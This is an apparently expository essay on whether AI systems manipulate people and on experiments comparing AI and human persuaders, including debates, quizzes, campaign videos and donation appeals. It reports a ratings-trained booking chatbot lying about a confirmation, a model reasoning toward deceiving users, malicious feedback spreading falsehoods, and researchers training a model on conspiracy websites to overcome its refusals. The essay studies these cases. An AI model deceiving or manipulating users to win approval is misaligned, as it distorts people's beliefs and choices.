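*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It found that conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", which includes the potential to distort someone's view of reality, got a higher share of positive ratings than average. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Still, the pattern suggests that real users could reward some of the same behavior that the simulated users did.

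### Manipulation without a manipulator's intention

One reply is that only people manipulate, and that talk of manipulative algorithms is shorthand for the people behind them. Susser and colleagues define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone covertly, which makes the technology a tool. This definition fits a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam messages, but it is too narrow for the Instagram engineer, or for an airline that trained its booking chatbot on ratings simply to please customers. A defender could say that the airline has a faulty product, like a medicine bottle with a misprinted dose. But the chatbot's lie survived training because it fooled people, which is not why the bottle has a misprint. A defender could instead say that carelessness is enough for manipulation, as Klenk does with the site owner whose software picks the best-selling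 web page.

Another reply is to define manipulation without reference to intention. Computer scientists who catalogue bad chatbot behaviour often do this without arguing for it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, defines one kind of manipulation as output patterns that steer people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction". Philosophers have been more cautious, and an example in the Cardiff post shows why. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has changed Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

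Under the post's added condition, an influence that bypasses rational decision-making is manipulation only if its tendency to do so partly explains why it is there. This excludes the stranger's face, since its effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger has that face. It includes the algorithm, which shows insurrection videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose. The two conditions together may still be too wide. A baby's cry presumably evolved because it makes adults act before they think, but few people would say that a newborn manipulates its parents. Taken literally, the account is also too narrow, because it excludes a false booking confirmation, which misinforms a customer without bypassing their reasoning.

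Klenk's account still involves a purpose, but no mind has to hold it. He suggests that indifference to reasons can lie in the function of a method of influence, and not only in why someone chose it. The function of a "watch next video" button is to keep people watching, whatever its designer intended, just as the function of a mousetrap is to catch mice. What a system was optimised to do is good evidence of its function. In 2024 Klenk treated chatbots trained for influence as a future possibility, and the reward model in *Levers* was an example a year later.

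This version handles the baby no better, since crying also has a biological function, but it classifies the booking chatbot correctly. It also distinguishes good optimisation from bad. A tutoring program that keeps whichever explanation helps pupils solve new problems is selecting for understanding, which is close to revealing reasons. If it kept whichever explanation pupils rated highest, it might select for flattery. But most systems have several functions. A company optimises a general chatbot to predict text, follow instructions, avoid harm and please users, and we can't tell from the account which of these functions explains a particular sentence.

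Another approach starts with the victim. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello would still be a victim of manipulation if Iago turned out to be a cyborg, but not if a bad dream had made him jealous. On this view, the machine's mind is irrelevant. But workers who strike over an unfair pay cut also act because of an injustice, and nobody has manipulated them, so the account depends mostly on what "in the right way" means.

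### Tarsney's test

Tarsney judges a statement only by its effect on people's beliefs and behaviour, regardless of the speaker's state of mind or the system's purpose. He compares these with what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions", where she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, for instance on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it. He doesn't assume that she reasons well. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from the ones she would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse.

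Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that a used car will soon need a major repair, but would put it at 60% if she had seen all the evidence and thought it over. A chatbot deceives her if it lowers her estimate to 20%, but not if it raises it to 50%. Raising it to 95% also deceives her, because her estimate is then off by 35 points instead of 30. The chatbot also manipulates her if it talks her into buying the car when, with full information, she would have preferred her original plan to keep looking.

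Tarsney compares people's judgements with those they would make if better informed, rather than with the truth, because he doesn't want AI systems managing people for their own good. If the standard were true belief, hiding evidence of a vaccine's side effects could count as honest whenever it gave people a more accurate belief that vaccines are safe. His approach also avoids a difficulty with rival definitions. *AI Deception* (2025) borrows from the study of animal signals and describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure "self-beneficial outcomes", so applying its definition requires deciding what benefits a chatbot.

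The test covers both booking tactics. The false confirmation is deceptive, and the remark about New York's weather is manipulative if the customer would still want to go after considering everything. The test also covers innocent mistakes. A chatbot that gives an out-of-date train time because a website was wrong would count as deceptive if the correct time was available elsewhere. Tarsney accepts that his terms cover behaviour people wouldn't normally call deceptive, because he wants stricter standards for AI than for humans. The test is too narrow, however, for anyone who thinks manipulation depends partly on the method of influence. A chatbot might get a smoker to quit by inventing a frightening statistic. If she would have wanted to quit on reflection, the chatbot has deceived her about the statistic but, by Tarsney's definition, hasn't manipulated her into quitting.

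In principle, researchers could measure all this by comparing people's views before a conversation, after it, and after a long period of informed reflection. Tarsney estimates that doing so for a single model would take thousands of hours of work, so it isn't realistic as a routine check.

In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects that definitions like Tarsney's include simple, less dangerous cases and miss what is distinctive about strategic deception. Berger's alternative uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any internal states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do. Even a thermostat has very limited ones. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe something false while g-believing the truth, and does so because it g-desires that they hold the false belief and g-believes that its behaviour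 will produce it. A booking chatbot that had only learned to follow every error message with a confirmation might meet Tarsney's definition but not Berger's.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often expressed a willingness to deceive the user for that supposed benefit. Although this looks like intent, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, and the researchers suspect that training had taught the model to rationalize whatever earned approval.

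### Who answers for the influence

The Cardiff University post concludes that if the algorithm is the manipulator, people should worry less about what individual engineers intended and more about whether companies took proper precautions before releasing the system. A company could then be to blame for manipulation it never intended, just as dog owners can be at fault for a bite they never wanted.

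Several parties contribute to the influence, though. Klenk (2025) writes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that generative AI redistributes responsibility among developers, the organisations that deploy their systems, and users, and sometimes obscures it. In the booking case, a developer chose to train on ratings, an airline gave the chatbot to customers who couldn't see whether the booking had worked, and the customers rewarded the lie. Customers who were themselves deceived bear little responsibility. Users who deliberately give dishonest ratings bear more, and *LLM Hypnosis* found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information through a model's answers to everyone else.

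A company's responsibility also depends on what it could have foreseen. The Instagram engineer has a much weaker excuse after seeing what the algorithm recommends than on the first day. The risks of training on approval are now well documented, so a developer that does it without checking for deception can't reasonably claim to be surprised if the model deceives people. The developer is also best placed to check. Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed the targeted behaviour, and that finding it may require inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which outsiders usually can't see.

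## Experiments that set AI against human persuaders

The damage a manipulative chatbot could do depends partly on how persuasive it is. People are the natural comparison, since campaigns, charities and fraudsters can already hire them. But the human side has varied widely between experiments. In some it was a survey worker with four minutes to type an opening statement, in one it was a campaign video, and in another it included world champion debaters.

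### Single messages

The first comparisons used short written texts that participants could not reply to. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments on policies such as a public smoking ban and an assault weapon ban. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had small effects, about the same size as those of messages by laypeople. Political consultants might have written more persuasive ones. But the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3's propaganda was slightly less persuasive than the human-written articles it imitated.

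In 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic compared human arguments with arguments by three generations of Claude. Each generation was more persuasive than the one before, and the arguments by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from the human ones. Nearly 4,000 people took part, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude 3 AI is almost as good as a human at persuading*. The 28 topics, such as whether companies should disclose their impact on the climate, were fairly unpolarised.

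A much larger test followed in April and May 2024. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, 25,982 American adults gave their views on a policy after reading either nothing or one message of 150 to 250 words. Researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models wrote the other 720. Small models, with roughly 7 to 13 billion parameters, did as well as the human writers. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not do significantly better than the humans. One possible explanation is that 200 words are too few for any writer to be much more persuasive than another. In another large experiment covered by *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, GPT-4's messages matched or beat those of professional political consultants.

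### Debates and quizzes

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) compared human and AI persuaders in live debates. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired each of them with another participant or with GPT-4. Each pair took randomly assigned sides on one of 30 topics, from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Each debater had four minutes for an opening, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, one debater could see the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

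The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), covers 900 participants. Those who debated a GPT-4 that had these personal details had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than those who debated a person, with an interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this is not an 81% increase in the chance of being persuaded. The article also reports that when the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This is the same result in another form, because odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 ÷ 2.812.

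The experiment shows that GPT-4 with personal details out-argued ordinary people, but it can't show that the details were the reason. Without them, GPT-4's advantage in the 2024 working paper was 21.3%, and a gap at least that large would occur about three times in ten even if GPT-4 and people were equally persuasive. The 2025 article reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with the details and GPT-4 without them, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected difference is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, so it could be due to chance.

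Those ordinary people had little reason to try hard, since they earned the same fee whether or not they changed anyone's mind. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for results. (The study is often cited under Schoenegger, another lead author.) They recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and made 888 of them quiz takers and 354 persuaders. The quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, optical illusions and future events. For each question, persuaders received secret instructions to push either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers gave the answer they were pushing. Some quiz takers talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a person, and others took the quiz alone.

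| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner pushed the right one | Correct answers when the partner pushed the wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than human partners did when arguing for correct answers, and lowered it more when arguing for wrong ones. Overall, quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

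That lead began at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because Claude became less successful at pushing wrong answers. Some quiz takers held on to a right answer with at least 80% confidence while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues explored these patterns after the fact, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the main result, but it suggests that people learned to discount an AI they had caught misleading them.

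A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, gave a weaker result. Quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time, against 59.3% for humans on the same kinds of question, which was not a significant difference. When arguing for wrong answers, DeepSeek persuaded quiz takers 34.7% of the time, against 28.2% for humans. But Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment, so they had not randomly assigned quiz takers to DeepSeek or a human.

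### Averaging the early studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the seven studies that met its criteria, which had 17,422 participants and gave twelve estimates of the difference between AI and humans. The studies used different scales, so the researchers converted each estimate into Hedges' g. This is the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation of individual participants' results, with a slight correction for small samples. A positive value means AI was more persuasive.

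The early studies show no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. Their pooled result was g = 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On an agreement scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, this puts AI ahead by half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of humans to 2 points in favour of AI.

But the twelve estimates varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76% of the variation to real differences between the studies. They tested three explanations: the model, the conversation design (a single message or an exchange) and the domain, such as politics or health. None was significant alone, but together they explained about 82% of the variation between studies. In this combined analysis, AI did 0.49 better against humans in exchanges than in single messages. It did 0.22 worse on politics than on health, and Claude did 0.24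 worse than GPT-4. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did 0.22 better than the newer GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

The 82% is less impressive once one sees which combinations the studies had tested. The number of estimates is in brackets.

| Model | Single message | Exchange |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | Health (2), politics (2), propaganda (1) | None |
| GPT-4 | Health (2) | Politics (2) |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | None | Politics (2), quiz (1) |

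GPT-4 was the only model tested in both formats, but its exchanges were about politics and its single messages about health. To separate the effect of format from that of subject, the analysis has to use results from GPT-3's family. According to the fitted numbers, GPT-4 did 0.27 better in political exchanges than in health messages, while GPT-3's family did 0.22 worse on politics than on health. If politics lowers GPT-4's score by the same amount, the exchange format must add 0.27 + 0.22 = 0.49. That may be right, but no study had compared the two formats with the same model on the same subject. The analysis also fits six numbers to the table's seven combinations of model, format and subject, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn of overfitting, in which a formula matches the quirks of a small set of data.

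Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies on 22 May 2025, and the newest model in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their average is good evidence that AI had no large, general lead over humans in the kinds of experiment people had run by then. It can't show how persuasive a later model would be, and the five estimates from GPT-3's family have no bearing on that. It also can't show how AI does in a particular setting, since AI could be well ahead in conversation and slightly behind in single messages, and the average difference could still be near zero. The contest with expert humans had already been running for two months when a journal published their work in December 2025.

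### Campaign videos

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared four AI models with adverts, using 12,988 participants in August 2025. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video of 30 to 60 seconds, in which a human advocate argued for the policy, raised the share of people who supported it by 13.5 points. Conversations with the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

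The evidence on the second issue, the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. The researchers instead took the effect of a similar advert from an earlier experiment and adjusted it to fit their new participants. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

These contests are unequal because the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns in a typical conversation, while the advocate had a minute at most. A campaign might still care about the comparison, because it would otherwise pay for short videos, but only if it can get voters to chat with a machine for that long.

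The earlier experiment, which used an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. It also supplied both of the political estimates for Claude in the meta-analysis, while GPT-4's political estimates came from debates against untrained survey workers. Claude may therefore look weaker in the meta-analysis partly because the campaign adverts it was compared with were more persuasive than the survey workers.

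### The contest with expert humans

Hackenburg and colleagues designed four experiments to give humans the best chance of winning. They ran them between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy issues, in the way described earlier, and the fourth measured donations. They used six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three opinion experiments, they instructed the models to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that this worked best.

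Five groups of human persuaders competed against the AI, although the last two groups in the table are largely the same people at different stages. The effects are in points on the agreement scale, relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Human effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth, no notice | 4.7 | 8.2 |
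| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, four days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about eight further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

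Everyone except the random laypeople also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters earned a further bonus of about £8 to £10 per conversation, depending on how persuasive they were compared with AI.

The tournament was meant to find talented amateurs. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 people recruited through Prolific held 9,475 conversations, and the researchers invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also voted on which policy positions to argue for, and everyone else had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

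Skill clearly mattered, since the debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople. But AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' 3.6-point lead over the random laypeople. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because they practise talking every day rather than typing.

Some people could be much more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. The researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average, because a handful of conversations gives a noisy measure of talent. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were higher than AI's by a nominally significant margin. If every human had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 such results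 would be expected by chance.

AI also led on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points. This gives no support to the objection that the humans lost because they argued with facts, which suits a machine, when people persuade better by telling stories and listening. It doesn't settle the question, because the persuaders chose their own approach and those who chose stories may have differed in other ways.

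### Coaching the debaters

People became better at board games by studying the programs that beat them, and the same might happen with persuasion. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, with notes on how far each one had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

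After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), so they may not have improved at all. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared each group only with the AI conversations from the same experiment, AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. The lead disappeared only when the researchers also restricted the AI to messages about as short as the debaters' own, sent about as slowly.

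Someone who trained against AI for a year might learn more than these debaters did in eight hours of coaching. The debaters also already had nearly nine years of competitive experience on average, so they had less left to learn than most people.

### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 professional canvassers to raise money for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers worked for AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give away as much of it as they liked after the conversation. The AI had instructions to present concrete facts about what a donation achieves, an approach that had worked in earlier research on political action.

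Compared with the control group, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Slightly more people donated after talking to AI, but the larger difference was in how much donors gave.

On this basis, Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, argues that this substantially overstates the result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The firm's own record supports the objection, since its donors to Save the Children gave an average of about £36.50 each, presumably from their own money rather than a bonus they had just received. The experiment does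 show that AI's advantage extends to what people do, not only what they say they believe, but it does not show how many people would give £36.50 because a chatbot asked them to.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations.

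| | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

At the follow-up, AI's remaining effect was small but detectable, while the humans' was indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4. AI kept about 14% of its original effect and humans about 5%, but the human estimate is too imprecise to show that AI's persuasion lasts proportionately longer. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main experiments, publishing their plans in advance, but did not preregister the follow-up.

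Even a small effect that lasts for months is some evidence that participants in these experiments were not just saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That motive could easily explain a higher rating five minutes after a conversation, but it much less plausibly explains a difference that remains months later.

In the donation experiment, by contrast, the participants who returned about four and a half months later received another £1 and chose again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on that second decision.

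### Opponents and settings the experiments left out

The experts in this contest were debaters and canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and nobody has tested them in this way. All the conversations in the contest were typed. A human voice or face might help a persuader, although the researchers cite experiments in which political videos persuaded people only slightly better than text. The website also handicapped the humans slightly. It disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-generated text, so they couldn't paste in prepared paragraphs either. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply.

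The people they were trying to persuade had volunteered, for about £12 an hour, to have a conversation with a stranger. People who would not volunteer for that might respond differently. Much everyday persuasion also happens between people who already know each other. A friend or a family doctor starts with trust that none of these human persuaders had, so AI's lead over strangers may not hold against someone the listener already trusts.

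People can also come to trust a chatbot. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. They followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and the human's 65%, and a record of good advice helped the AI more than the humans. The human advisers were other participants, so this was an easy contest for AI by the standards of 2026. But in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI lost much of its lead over ten questions as people noticed it arguing for wrong answers. Repeated contact may therefore widen or narrow AI's advantage, depending on how often the AI is right and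 whether people can find out.

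## Experiments on what makes AI persuasive

Coaching brought the debaters closer to AI in persuasiveness, but only slowing the AI down closed the gap. The leading explanation for AI's advantage is therefore the amount of information it can deliver. Researchers have also tested personalisation, special training, different instructions and model size.

### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment of the expert study, the elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues added a constrained AI, which wrote about 55 words per message and took about 92 seconds to reply.

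The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. Each new target was (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the average length they wanted, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of conversations completed. For example, if they wanted 51 words and the model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

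The unconstrained AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The constrained AI's lead was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the constrained AI were about as long as those with the unconstrained AI, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 6.5, but they contained about 12 fact-checkable claims each, down from about 37.

Participants' ratings of their partner also suggest that the AI persuades through information. The constraint lowered ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much participants had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood them fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the constrained AI seemed more human.

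Software randomly assigned people to the two versions, so the constraint must have caused the loss of persuasiveness. It's harder to tell which part of the constraint was responsible, because the researchers changed length and speed together, and a short message has less room for claims, examples and answers to objections.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared claim density with persuasive effect across 13 conditions, covering different kinds of human persuader and different versions of AI. They put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts as the same step as going from 10 to 20. A straight line through the 13 points had an R² of 0.89, meaning claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions. The fit was about as good for the human conditions alone and the AI conditions alone.

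This figure describes averages over hundreds of conversations, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals. It doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why one person changes her mind and another doesn't.

There are good reasons to suspect that making more claims causes more persuasion. The pattern also holds among humans alone, so differences between people and machines can't fully explain it. When the researchers analysed the number of claims and the number of words together, claims predicted persuasion better. Once they accounted for claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But they didn't assign anyone a number of claims to make. A persuader who knows more facts may also choose better arguments, and those arguments could be the cause of the persuasion.

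Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made four or five afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive than they were, which fits the theory badly. If the number of claims were all that mattered, the AI should have been more persuasive, so the debaters presumably made up the difference in some other way.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, the data can't show how. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People might also treat a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, whatever the claims are.

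In the quiz experiment, Claude's lead over paid human persuaders was partly linked to its use of "maximizers", words that express extreme conviction. In the expert study, AI used fewer of these words than the humans did and was still more persuasive, which counts against the idea that maximizers explain AI's advantage.

### Model size, post-training and instructions

The *Levers* study used random assignment to test several possible causes of AI persuasiveness. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The table gives the average change in persuasive effect, in points on the agreement scale.

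| What changed | Change in effect |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o held a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | +2.9 |
| Developers used ten times as much computing power in pre-training | +1.6 |
| OpenAI changed GPT-4o's post-training between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 |
| A reward model chose each reply, in open models | +2.3 |
| A reward model chose each reply, in companies' finished models | +0.6 |
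| Researchers fine-tuned open models on persuasive dialogues | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Instructions stressed facts and evidence, instead of just saying to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| The model had information about the participant | +0.4 |

The researchers used computing power as their measure of model size and estimated its effect by fitting a line across all the models. Among open models that they had post-trained in the same way, the gain was slightly larger, at 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Among the companies' own models, it was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so size was a poor predictor of which product would persuade best.

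The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which are probably much larger, and more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is probably the same size. On the fitted line, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two GPT-4o versions. Models of similar size can therefore differ greatly in persuasiveness. The comparison doesn't show why, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about its post-training and the companies' models differ in other ways too.

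The experiments on instructions are easier to interpret, because the researchers wrote the instructions and assigned them at random. They tried eight, including a basic one to "be as persuasive as you can". Telling a model to provide facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Two techniques that persuasion researchers have recommended did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences.

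The instruction to use facts also led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. This is stronger evidence that information matters than the correlation across persuaders, because participants were randomly assigned to the fact-heavy version. Across all the randomised conditions, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, leaving more than half unexplained. An instruction to argue from evidence may also change a chatbot's tone and the quality of its reasoning.

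Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of model, training, instructions and personalisation would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the estimate was 26.5.

### Training models to persuade

The reward model is the best evidence that deliberate training can make AI more persuasive to people. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which made Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive AI, and the safeguards on a company's chatbot wouldn't prevent this.

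The method worked less well on the companies' finished models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent drafts, which gives the reward model less to choose between. The reward model also chose only among drafts written under the same instructions. Letting it choose between a story and a list of facts, for example, might have made the messages more persuasive.

Fine-tuning on successful dialogues barely helped in *Levers*, but fine-tuning did help in a smaller experiment with written texts. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused an instruction to be more persuasive, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments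 from Anthropic's earlier persuasion research. Finally, they trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had changed people's ratings more.

The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Fine-tuning on arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. Training on pairs added only 0.03, which was not significant. GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than neutral ones did.

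The different starting points may explain why fine-tuning helped here but not in *Levers*. The *Levers* models could already hold an ordinary conversation and were instructed to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their persuasion-trained model with one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, so part of the gain may have come from learning to write a normal argument again.

Reinforcement learning may also make AI more persuasive. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested this using the theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender chooses a rule for what information to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule updates her beliefs correctly. The sender can still gain by revealing only part of what he knows.

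Suppose 30% of a dealer's used cars are good, and a buyer will take any car that is at least 50% likely to be good. She buys none of them if the dealer reveals nothing about their quality, and only the good 30% if he reveals everything. But suppose he announces that he will recommend every good car and three in seven of the bad ones. He then recommends 60% of his cars, half of which are good, so the buyer accepts every recommendation and he sells twice as many cars as he would by revealing everything, without lying about his rule.

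Cheng and You trained a model with only 3 billion parameters to influence another language model, and rewarded it when the other model moved towards the chosen position. It became about as persuasive as much larger models, and its skill carried over to persuading other models. They did not test it on humans, though 45 people checked whether the other model's reactions seemed reasonable. Cheng and You cite earlier research in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly, so a model that learns to persuade other models may not persuade people any better.

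### Personalisation

Personalisation made models only 0.43 points more persuasive in *Levers* (interval 0.22 to 0.64), though fears about AI persuasion often involve a chatbot that knows everything about you. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In other versions, they also trained the model or the reward model with nine further details, such as age and party. No method added more than one point.

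Other studies seem to disagree. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They also say the GPT-4 debates show a large effect of personalisation, but they use the comparison with human debaters. In the corrected comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details, the difference could be due to chance.

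The debate result is compatible with the very small effect in *Levers*. If ratings in *Levers* had a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.43 points would be 0.017 standard deviations. Using the standard formula d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π, where d is the effect in standard deviations, that is roughly a 3% increase in odds. This is inside the corrected interval from the debates, which also includes zero. *Levers* gives a much more precise estimate because it had many more participants.

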